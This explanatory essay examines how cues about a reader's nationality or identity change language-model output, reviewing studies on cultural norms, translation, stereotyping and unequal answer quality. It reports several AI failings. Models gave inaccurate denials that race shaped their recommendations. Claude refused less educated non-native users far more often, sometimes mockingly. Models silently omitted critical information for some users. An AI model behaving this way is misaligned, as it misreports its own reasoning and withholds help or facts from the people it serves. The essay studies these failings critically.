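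The difference matters even more when the reader is someone else, because hints usually come from the writer. Suppose a French cook mentions shopping at Fnac and then asks for a recipe, planning to send it to a friend in Chicago who doesn't use Celsius. The better a model is at using hints, the more likely it is to give the oven temperature as 40 °C. Adding "The recipe is for a friend in Chicago" points it to 104 °F instead. With a small model that doesn't reliably connect countries with units, "use Fahrenheit" would be safer.

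## What the model does not know about the reader's culture

A cue such as "the reader is a supervisor in Japan" can bring out only customs the model learned in training. The Japanese emails were an easy case, because textbooks and business guides spell out how to address a superior in Japan. Much of what people find appropriate is never written down so plainly. Few texts explain how Algerians feel about someone singing in a restaurant, or whether Saudis feel the same.

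### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests how much models have learned about such unwritten rules by comparing four models' estimates with the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviors, such as kissing, arguing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations, such as a party or a public park.

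In a forecasting prompt, the researchers told GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to estimate the average rating. This is a favorable test of the models' knowledge because the researchers asked for the norm directly, whereas a model given an audience cue has to infer that a norm applies.

Eriksson and colleagues measured the size of the estimated differences separately from their pattern. For each scenario, they calculated how widely the ratings varied between societies, using the standard deviation (SD):

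compression = SD of the model's estimates / SD of the survey averages

A compression of 1 means that the model's estimates vary as much as the real ratings, and a lower value means that it makes societies look too similar. The cross-cultural correlation shows whether the model places the right societies at the permissive and strict ends. Suppose three societies rate arguing at a party −2, −1 and 0, and a model estimates −1.5, −1 and −0.5. Its compression is 0.5, but its correlation is 1. If the estimates were reversed, its compression would still be 0.5, but its correlation would be −1.

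The table shows the averages. The last column gives the correlation across the 150 scenarios within a single society.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models estimated the differences between societies at 43 to 49 percent of the size measured in the survey, and their estimates of which societies were stricter about what correlated only weakly with the survey results. Chance variation in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raised the estimated differences to between 47 and 54 percent of the survey's, and correcting the correlations for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised them to between 0.26 and 0.40.

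The models were much better at predicting which behaviors people within a society accept in which situations. They exaggerated the contrasts, with ratings that varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as people's, so they were not simply defaulting to safe ratings near the middle of the scale.

### How much naming the society helped

A low compression value may look like timidity that a bolder model could correct, but bolder estimates would make these forecasts worse. Let *s* be the compression and *r* the cross-cultural correlation for a typical scenario. As a share of the real variation between societies, the model's squared error is

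1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

A model that gave the correct worldwide average for every society would have an *s* of 0 and an error of 1. The figures in the table give errors of 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. If GPT-5's estimates varied as much as the survey ratings but correlated with them no better than they do now, its error would rise to 1.46.

This calculation is rough because it averages over all scenarios and ignores errors in a scenario's overall level. But it suggests that for a typical everyday norm, these models' estimates for a named society were hardly better than assuming people everywhere agree.

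The models know broad values better. When Daryani and colleagues named a country, the models' answers fell close to that country's real position on the map of survey values, and most models kept countries about as far apart as the survey did. The largest compression was 0.65, for Claude Opus 4.8 on the axis from traditional to secular values. A model can evidently learn that Jordan is more religious than Sweden without learning where Jordanians consider phone use rude.

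### Why models judged kissing better than talking

GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting, 0.42 for swearing, 0.28 for laughing out loud, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' correlations followed much the same order.

The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behavior would see as its main problem. The more often respondents chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better the models did. This held even after the researchers controlled for how much societies disagreed about each scenario. They first noticed the pattern in GPT-5's results, then predicted it for the other three models and found it in all three.

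Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity. A travel guide may well warn visitors about kissing in public but is unlikely to mention where people chat. This explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviors. If it is right, a cue should work better for customs that people comment on, such as Japanese honorifics, than for habits they follow without discussing, such as how much small talk to make before a request.

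### Prompting in the local language

Asking in another language might bring out knowledge that an English prompt doesn't. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), this is because texts in a culture's main language probably contain knowledge that is scarcer in other languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated their test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own translations.

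| Model | Compression: English | Compression: local language | Correlation: English | Correlation: local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.304 | 0.427 |

The correlations rose modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. Compression improved much more in two of the models, but larger differences between societies aren't necessarily more accurate. A model may use the rating scale differently in German and Turkish, which would make Germany and Turkey look different even if the model had learned nothing about either country.

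The researchers checked this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When the questions about each country were in its own language instead of English, Claude's estimates varied almost twice as much, and its compression value rose from 0.41 to 0.80. But the share of the real differences it recovered hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.41, so the additional variation was mostly unrelated to how the countries actually differ. GPT-5 didn't recover more of the real differences either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini seemed to improve, but too little to rule out chance.

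Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison because people in both countries took the same Arabic version of the survey, so translation can't explain differences between their answers. The Arabic prompts differed only in the name of the society, so any real difference in a model's estimates must come from what it has learned about Algerians and Saudis.

The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, on a scale where 0 means not recovering the surveyed differences at all and 1 means recovering them in full. These results cover only one pair of countries and at most 30 scenarios, but naming an Algerian reader in a prompt may have little more effect than naming an Arab one.

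### Missing knowledge or failed elicitation

Eriksson and colleagues caution that their results can't show why the models failed. The models may have learned little about individual societies, the prompts may not have brought out what they had learned, or the models may have been poor at turning that knowledge into numbers.

The gains from local languages are some evidence that the model had knowledge the original prompt didn't elicit, because translating a question adds no facts about the society. But other changes to the prompt helped little, including asking directly how appropriate a behavior was and using a scale from 0 to 100. Since most respondents were students, the researchers also had GPT-5 estimate the answers of university students, which raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Reasoning didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5, which reasoned before every answer, had a correlation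 of 0.27, and GPT-5.4, which never did, had one of 0.24.

Methods that work inside a model could help show whether it lacks local knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. Steering vectors, for example, brought out local knowledge that a model had not used when the question's language was its only hint. If they also improved estimates about talking and newspapers, that would mean the model already had the knowledge.

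Some of the error may come from the survey, because its respondents, whose average age was 28, were not a representative sample. However, the students' averages were almost identical to those of all respondents, and the survey agreed fairly well with nationally representative surveys on three broader values, including belief in God.

In the same study, the models' default ratings resembled their own estimates of American norms more than the norms Americans reported. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their estimates for the United States, and for Claude the United States came second to Australia. But when the researchers compared these default ratings with what people in the 90 societies had said, the United States was only between the 4th and 24th closest.

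### Facts, idioms and puns

Models also handle some kinds of cultural content better than others. Chen and Zhou (2026) had a model translate 140 excerpts from Chinese tourism texts into English with either a minimal prompt or one that explicitly addressed culture. According to expert ratings, the cultural prompt helped with customs, cuisine and architecture but did little for rhetoric and poetry.

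The model explained cultural references mainly when the prompt called for it, so it had probably learned facts that it didn't use by default. When it did explain, it was not very selective. A tourist may want to know what is in a dish but not need a note on every carved beam. Chen and Zhou leave what actual readers prefer to later research.

*Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in marketing emails. In the study, 75 native speakers of 15 languages rated translations by seven models on a scale from 0 to 3. References to holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts such as "zero-waste" 2.19, compared with 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. The models were also most likely to leave idioms in English.

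Every prompt in that study named the language and the country, so these weaknesses persisted despite a cue. Because the study didn't test prompts without the country, it can't show whether the cue helped. It also used only four idioms and four puns, so one untranslatable joke could noticeably lower the average.

Translating an idiom takes more than knowing what it means. A Chinese saying goes, "Speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives." Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, give "speak of the devil" as a good English version. A model can correctly identify Cao Cao as a warlord and still translate the saying badly, because it has to produce the phrase English speakers use in the same situation.

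In tests on passages from novels, Yuan and colleagues found that models did well with terms for places and nature and struggled most with symbols and wordplay. Knowing the right cultural fact usually helped, but models often failed to use facts they could recognize. By default, they stayed close to the meaning of the original. Asking for natural, culturally appropriate text for the new readers tended to improve fluency and the effect of the passage. An audience cue may also help by changing how freely the model translates, even when it brings out no additional knowledge.

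One risk of freer translation is that the model will invent an idiom or proverb. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tested six models on Persian idioms and proverbs. Most had trouble telling real expressions from plausible fakes, and they often invented expressions when translating from English. When a prompt asks for local color, a speaker of the language should check that any idioms or proverbs in the output exist.

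### Cultural references that models leave out

Some omissions are hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. In the parlor game *Dixit*, one player gives a clue to a surreal picture, hoping that some but not all of the others will identify it. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) compared people's clues from 350 rounds with the clues that six open models gave for the same cards. For a cloaked figure in the snow, the human player chose "Let it go", a song from the film *Frozen*, while one model wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak".

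A longer prompt instructed the models to consider how the other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative language. Their clues became more figurative, with those from GLM-4.6V-Flash, the most literal model, rising from 1.03 to 2.61 on a three-point scale, above the human average of 2.42. But the prompt had no clear effect on cultural references. About 43 percent of the human clues depended on cultural knowledge, compared with 4 percent of the models' clues across both prompts.

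The comparison somewhat favors people, who chose their own pictures and often already had a clue in mind. But models trained on vast amounts of English text have almost certainly encountered the songs and films that people referred to. The models' style was easier to change than their tendency to avoid references.

The prompt didn't describe the other players, so the experiment did not test an audience cue. A model told that the players were American parents of young children might have come up with *Frozen*. Kommers and colleagues leave open whether describing the audience would help. They also tested only models with up to 35 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

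### Do short cues work only for well-represented languages?

Tenzer and colleagues limit their advice on short cues to well-represented languages, but they tested only Japanese. Researchers could test this limit directly by having a model translate the same emails into, say, Japanese, Swahili and Yoruba with no cue, with a short cue and with a full set of norms, then asking native speakers to rate the translations. If Tenzer and colleagues are right, the short cue should give most of the benefit in Japanese, and the norms should add much more in Yoruba than in Japanese. No such test appears to have been published.

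The indirect evidence partly supports them. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the meaning of idioms in 18 languages from four options, without context. A low-resource language is one with little digital text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 25%.

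| Model | High-resource (Chinese, Japanese, Russian) | Medium-resource (such as Indonesian) | Low-resource (such as Yoruba and Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 97.7 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8 | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4 | 86.9 | 67.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.8 | 53.6 | 43.4 |

The strongest models knew most idioms even in low-resource languages, while smaller models fell much further behind. A large model may therefore have more knowledge of these languages for a short cue to draw on than Tenzer and colleagues assume.

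Almheiri and colleagues used GPT-5 to draft example dialogues and had native speakers correct them. The drafts in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic were almost unusable, and the speakers rewrote nearly all of them. Adding a paragraph about etiquette to the prompt can't fix poor writing in the language, which may explain why Merx and colleagues found small gains in Gujarati and Zulu. Detailed instructions should help most when a model writes the language well but hasn't learned a particular custom.

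Other information in the prompt can make up for some missing knowledge. When Almheiri and colleagues put idioms from low-resource languages in a conversation instead of a single sentence, the models' average score rose from 47 to 54 percent. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) tested 19 systems on expressions such as "cut from a tree", which describes someone without family. Putting the expression in a sentence helped some systems and tasks more than others.

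Having plenty of text in a language doesn't guarantee that a model knows its speakers' cultures, either. Arabic is a major language, yet no model recovered the differences between Algerian and Saudi norms. Daryani and colleagues note that most of the East and Southeast Asian countries with large errors in their study have languages with a lot of online text. In the marketing emails, raters scored Taiwanese Mandarin above Swahili and Urdu, but also above Spanish.

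The amount of text in a language is therefore only a rough guide to whether a short cue will be enough. It also matters whether people have written about the particular custom, and whether they distinguish the reader's country from its neighbors. A user could check by asking the model to describe the custom before asking for the letter, although a confident answer could still be wrong.

### Further training and retrieved material

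When a model lacks knowledge of the reader's culture, developers can train it further or have it look up local material. Training can improve language skills. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Seed-X, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 4.76 out of 7 for culture-aware translation. Qwen2.5, a general model, scored 4.10 at the same size and 4.91 with 72 billion parameters. But specialization alone isn't enough, since NLLB-200, an older translation model, scored 3.10.

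Training for a particular culture has a weaker record. Luther and Brown say attempts in Sweden and Japan had "limited results". Training on a larger model's output greatly reduced the smallest Gemma model's failures in Javanese, but this method can't teach a small model customs that the larger one hasn't learned.

Retrieval doesn't require retraining, because the system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that language models used supplied cultural information better than older translation systems did, especially for terms with no established translation. GPT-4 improved greatly on etiquette stories once the prompt stated the rule, which shows how much a system could gain if it always found the right passage.

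Neither method can supply a custom that nobody has written down. A search could find the correct form of address for a Japanese section chief, but perhaps nothing on whether Algerians mind someone singing in a restaurant. A developer could add the results of the everyday-norms survey to the collection, which would cover those 150 scenarios. For most other unwritten customs, someone would first have to ask the people who follow them.

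## Stereotypes, unequal quality and who should name the reader

Even a model that had learned every custom in Japan couldn't infer from them how a particular Japanese person likes to be addressed. A supervisor in Tokyo who grew up in California, for example, might prefer emails that start with the request. If an employee accurately writes "the reader is a Japanese supervisor" in the prompt, the model will probably put a set phrase and an apology before the request.

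Suppose we rate directness from 1 to 7. The average preference in Japanese offices is 3, the model's default is 5, and this supervisor prefers 6. A cue that moves the email to the Japanese average increases the supervisor's error from 1 to 3. The same cue helps everyone who prefers a rating below 4, and that may well include most of the supervisor's colleagues.

In practice, the model relies on its own picture of the group rather than the true average. That picture may be a stereotype or make the group look more uniform than it is. A separate harm is that describing a person in the prompt can make the answer less accurate or less complete.

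### Stereotyped recommendations

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots recommend different universities and neighborhoods to Americans of different races. They sent about 120,000 computer-generated requests to seven models. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others implied it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave no sign of it. The researchers then looked up the racial makeup of each recommended place in government statistics.

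When users stated a race other than white, the recommendations shifted strongly towards places where more people of that race live or study. Hints about activities and organizations had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect had very little. The responses also reflected assumptions about preferences that users had not expressed. For example, when users said they were Asian, the models tended to describe universities as focused on science and technology.

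A user who says "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want the answer to reflect that, but a user who mentions volunteering has not asked for this and may not be Black. Such users also can't find out by asking the model whether race influenced its recommendations. The researchers asked this after each request. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighborhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

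| Model | No sign of race | Model denied that race mattered | Model said that race mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1 | 15.1 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The models usually acknowledged the largest effects, but their denials were unreliable. When they denied that race mattered, the share of Black residents was still 2 to 6.5 percentage points higher than when the request gave no sign of race. The differences for universities were mostly smaller. The denials weren't necessarily deliberate, since a model may be unable to identify reliably what influenced its earlier answer.

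White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, so leaving race out did not make the recommendations neutral. The default already suited white users, and other users had to reveal their race to get anything different. Survey answers had the same problem, because the default resembled the views of people in wealthy Western countries.

### Less variety than real people

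*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) reports studies in which 3,200 Americans answered questions in their own words about subjects such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions with persona prompts for 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability.

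For nearly every identity, the models' answers were less varied than people's. When the researchers sorted GPT-4's 100 answers to a question into five categories, the answers typically covered only about three. When asked to answer as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. Human participants mentioned complications that the models' answers left out, such as using both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's output more random didn't fix this, because the text became incoherent before it was as varied in meaning as people's answers.

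The answers also often sounded like an outsider's idea of the group. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which people who mention a group by name are often not members of it. The phrase "Japanese supervisor" could have the same problem, since much of the English text containing it is probably advice for foreigners.

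For personas of Black men and women, using a typical name instead of a label often brought the model's answers closer to what members of the group wrote. Names helped less with white personas, and the researchers tried only two names per group.

These were persona prompts, so they show how models speak as members of a group, not how they speak to those members. But a model with a narrow idea of Japanese supervisors is likely to write to them as if they all fit it. This fits with Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that stating a country made stories more alike.

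### Worse answers for some users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions. The models answered each question both after a short biography of the user and without one. The biographies varied in the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

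GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when given a biography of a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when given none. The declines on science questions were smaller, and GPT-4's was not significant for less educated users. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. For some highly educated users, however, Claude was more accurate with a biography than without one.

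Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. Refusals counted as inaccurate answers, which explains part of the drop in accuracy. In one refusal, Claude called the question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged about 44 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, but less than 1 percent of those to highly educated users.

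Models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these exaggerate the traits. Real users rarely introduce themselves in such exaggerated terms. The study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026 but covers models from 2024.

Some newer models also give less complete answers to certain users. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five recent models 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, along with notes presented as memories of the user. Three of the models left out critical information 7 to 12 percentage points more often when the notes described the user as anxious and bad with numbers than when the notes were irrelevant.

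Users who write less fluent English may get worse answers even when nothing in the prompt describes them. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency. Thirty-four open-weight models responded to 5,000 of these versions, and another model rated the responses. A prompt that scored one point higher out of four on one aspect of fluency was associated with a response rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale, compared with about 0.21 points for using a model ten times as large. Part of the effect may be unavoidable, because one aspect of fluency was how well the request developed its ideas, and a vague request is harder to fulfill.

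Quality also depends on the culture a cue names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. A model prompted to write for an Ethiopian reader therefore has less accurate knowledge to draw on.

In these experiments, the prompt described the person asking. Describing someone else as the reader might have a different effect, but asking for what the reader needs would be safer. "Use short sentences and explain legal terms" is less likely to make a model leave out facts than "the reader left school at fourteen".

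### Predicting what will puzzle a reader

A country cue can also fail because people in the same country differ so much. *Reading between the Lines* (Saha, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could predict which phrases in 57 book reviews would cause a reader difficulty for cultural reasons, given the reader's country and preference for fiction or nonfiction. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury later used the marked reviews from this study to test whether models could recognize a reader's country.

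Readers had marked about half of the phrases it predicted (precision of about 0.49), and it found about two thirds of the cultural phrases they had marked (recall of about 0.65). Recall was similar for all three countries. Indian readers often marked "Al Gore", while Americans and Mexicans had trouble with "topper from engineering institute", a common Indian way to describe a top student.

Readers within a country agreed only slightly more than chance on which cultural phrases were difficult (0.11 to 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so no model could do very well at this task with only the reader's country. GPT-4o underestimated this variety. Its predictions for fiction and nonfiction readers in the same country overlapped more than the phrases those readers actually marked.

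The precision figure may be too low, because only eight of the readers were Indian and a phrase that none of them marked might still puzzle other Indians. But both scores could be inflated, because the researchers used GPT-4o itself to classify which of the readers' phrases were cultural, and they counted fairly loose matches between the model's phrases and the readers' phrases.

### Statement, setting or inference

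The writer can state who the reader is, choose a setting in the software, or let the model infer this from names and context. Writers often know the reader personally, so they can mention that a supervisor grew up in California or leave nationality out. But they have to do this for every message, and they may have stereotypes of their own. A writer who has only a name and an address in Osaka may know little more than the model.

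Tenzer and colleagues suggest that email and translation tools offer settings such as a "Japanese workplace" profile, which would ensure honorifics and indirect expressions, and a "U.S. workplace" profile, which would emphasize clarity and directness. Users wouldn't need to write complex prompts and, unlike with a hidden default, they could see that the software was adapting the text and choose how. However, the email study tested prompts, not an interface, so it can't show whether people would choose these profiles sensibly.

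One objection is that a menu of national profiles fixes stereotypes in place. "Japanese workplace" is the wrong choice for the supervisor from California, even though it looks like the obvious one. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that demographic labels in persona prompts can make differences between groups seem innate. A menu can also imply knowledge that the model lacks. It could list Algeria and Saudi Arabia separately, although the models in the everyday-norms study could not recover the differences between them.

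A typed cue that names Japan has the same problem, but a menu could at least display the instructions each profile adds to the prompt. The writer could then delete "be indirect" and keep the honorifics. Developers could also name profiles after situations, such as "formal request to a superior", and let the choice of language determine the honorifics.

Inference takes no effort, but it is the hardest method to check. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and teasing from friends. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's activations, the model's inference about who the user was.

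In conversations about things stereotypically associated with Asian people, the classifier identified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent when the topics were neutral. But when users asked directly about their own race, the models almost never named the stereotyped group.

Stating an identity helped but didn't always override the hints. When users said they were white but discussed interests associated with another race, Gemma's activations matched that race more often than the stated one. The effect on its answers was weaker and mainly concerned gender. Larger models may do better, but a Japanese surname and a Tokyo address could similarly reduce the effect of stating that the supervisor grew up in California. Models also often infer a background without adapting the text to it, so writers who want the text to change can't count on inference.

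*Culturally Yours* (Pandey, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) is a reading assistant that uses a person's country, region and age group to highlight phrases in an article that they may not know. The reader removes unnecessary highlights and adds missing ones, and the tool adjusts its prompt for the next article. In a trial with 13 people from eight countries, most rated its personalization 3 or 4 out of 5. Participants still made more than one correction for every two phrases that ended up highlighted. The published averages combine all the articles, so they don't show whether the tool needed fewer corrections over time.

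This approach suits a reading assistant because the reader uses it directly. A supervisor who receives an email can't correct the prompt behind it. The writer could correct it after seeing the supervisor's reply, if the software saved corrections for each recipient instead of each country.

### Describing the relationship instead of the nationality

Instead of naming a country, a writer could describe the reader as "my manager, formal, dislikes long openings". This gives the model the reader's rank and preferences, which directly affect the wording, so it doesn't have to guess them from a nationality. The same description works for both the supervisor from California and one who has never left Tokyo.

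The best evidence for such cues comes from Merx and colleagues' translation briefs, such as the one about a sarcastic message between friends. But those briefs covered audience, tone and purpose together, and the researchers didn't compare them with a cue about nationality.

*HEART-Bench* (2026) offers indirect evidence that details about an individual help. Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted a persona's decisions on 673 items with 65 percent accuracy when given only the persona's memories, and 78 percent when also given a profile of the persona's personality, values and habits. However, the profile was much longer than a cue, and predicting a decision is different from writing an email that someone will like.

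Preferences can also have unintended effects. In Cahyono's study, the note "prefers short, simple answers" made all five models leave out critical information more often. The share of answers missing at least one critical item rose from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 12 percent for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78 and 96 percent of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

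Short answers can still be complete. The same Gemini model kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer about where to put a generator. Cahyono found that most of the models left out less if they listed the essential points before considering the user's profile. A narrow preference should also be safer, because "dislikes long openings" affects only the greeting, while "likes short emails" might lead the model to leave out the reason for a delay in an email to the supervisor.

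If the email is in Japanese, the prompt still needs to include the supervisor's rank and surname, because the language requires a choice of honorifics. A suitable cue that avoids generalizing about Japanese people might be "This is to my manager, Ms. Tanaka. Use normal business honorifics, but put the request in the first sentence."

A writer who doesn't know the manager's preferences could look at how she responds to other people's emails, or ask a colleague. The style of her own emails is a less reliable guide, since a manager can be blunt with subordinates and still expect them to be polite.
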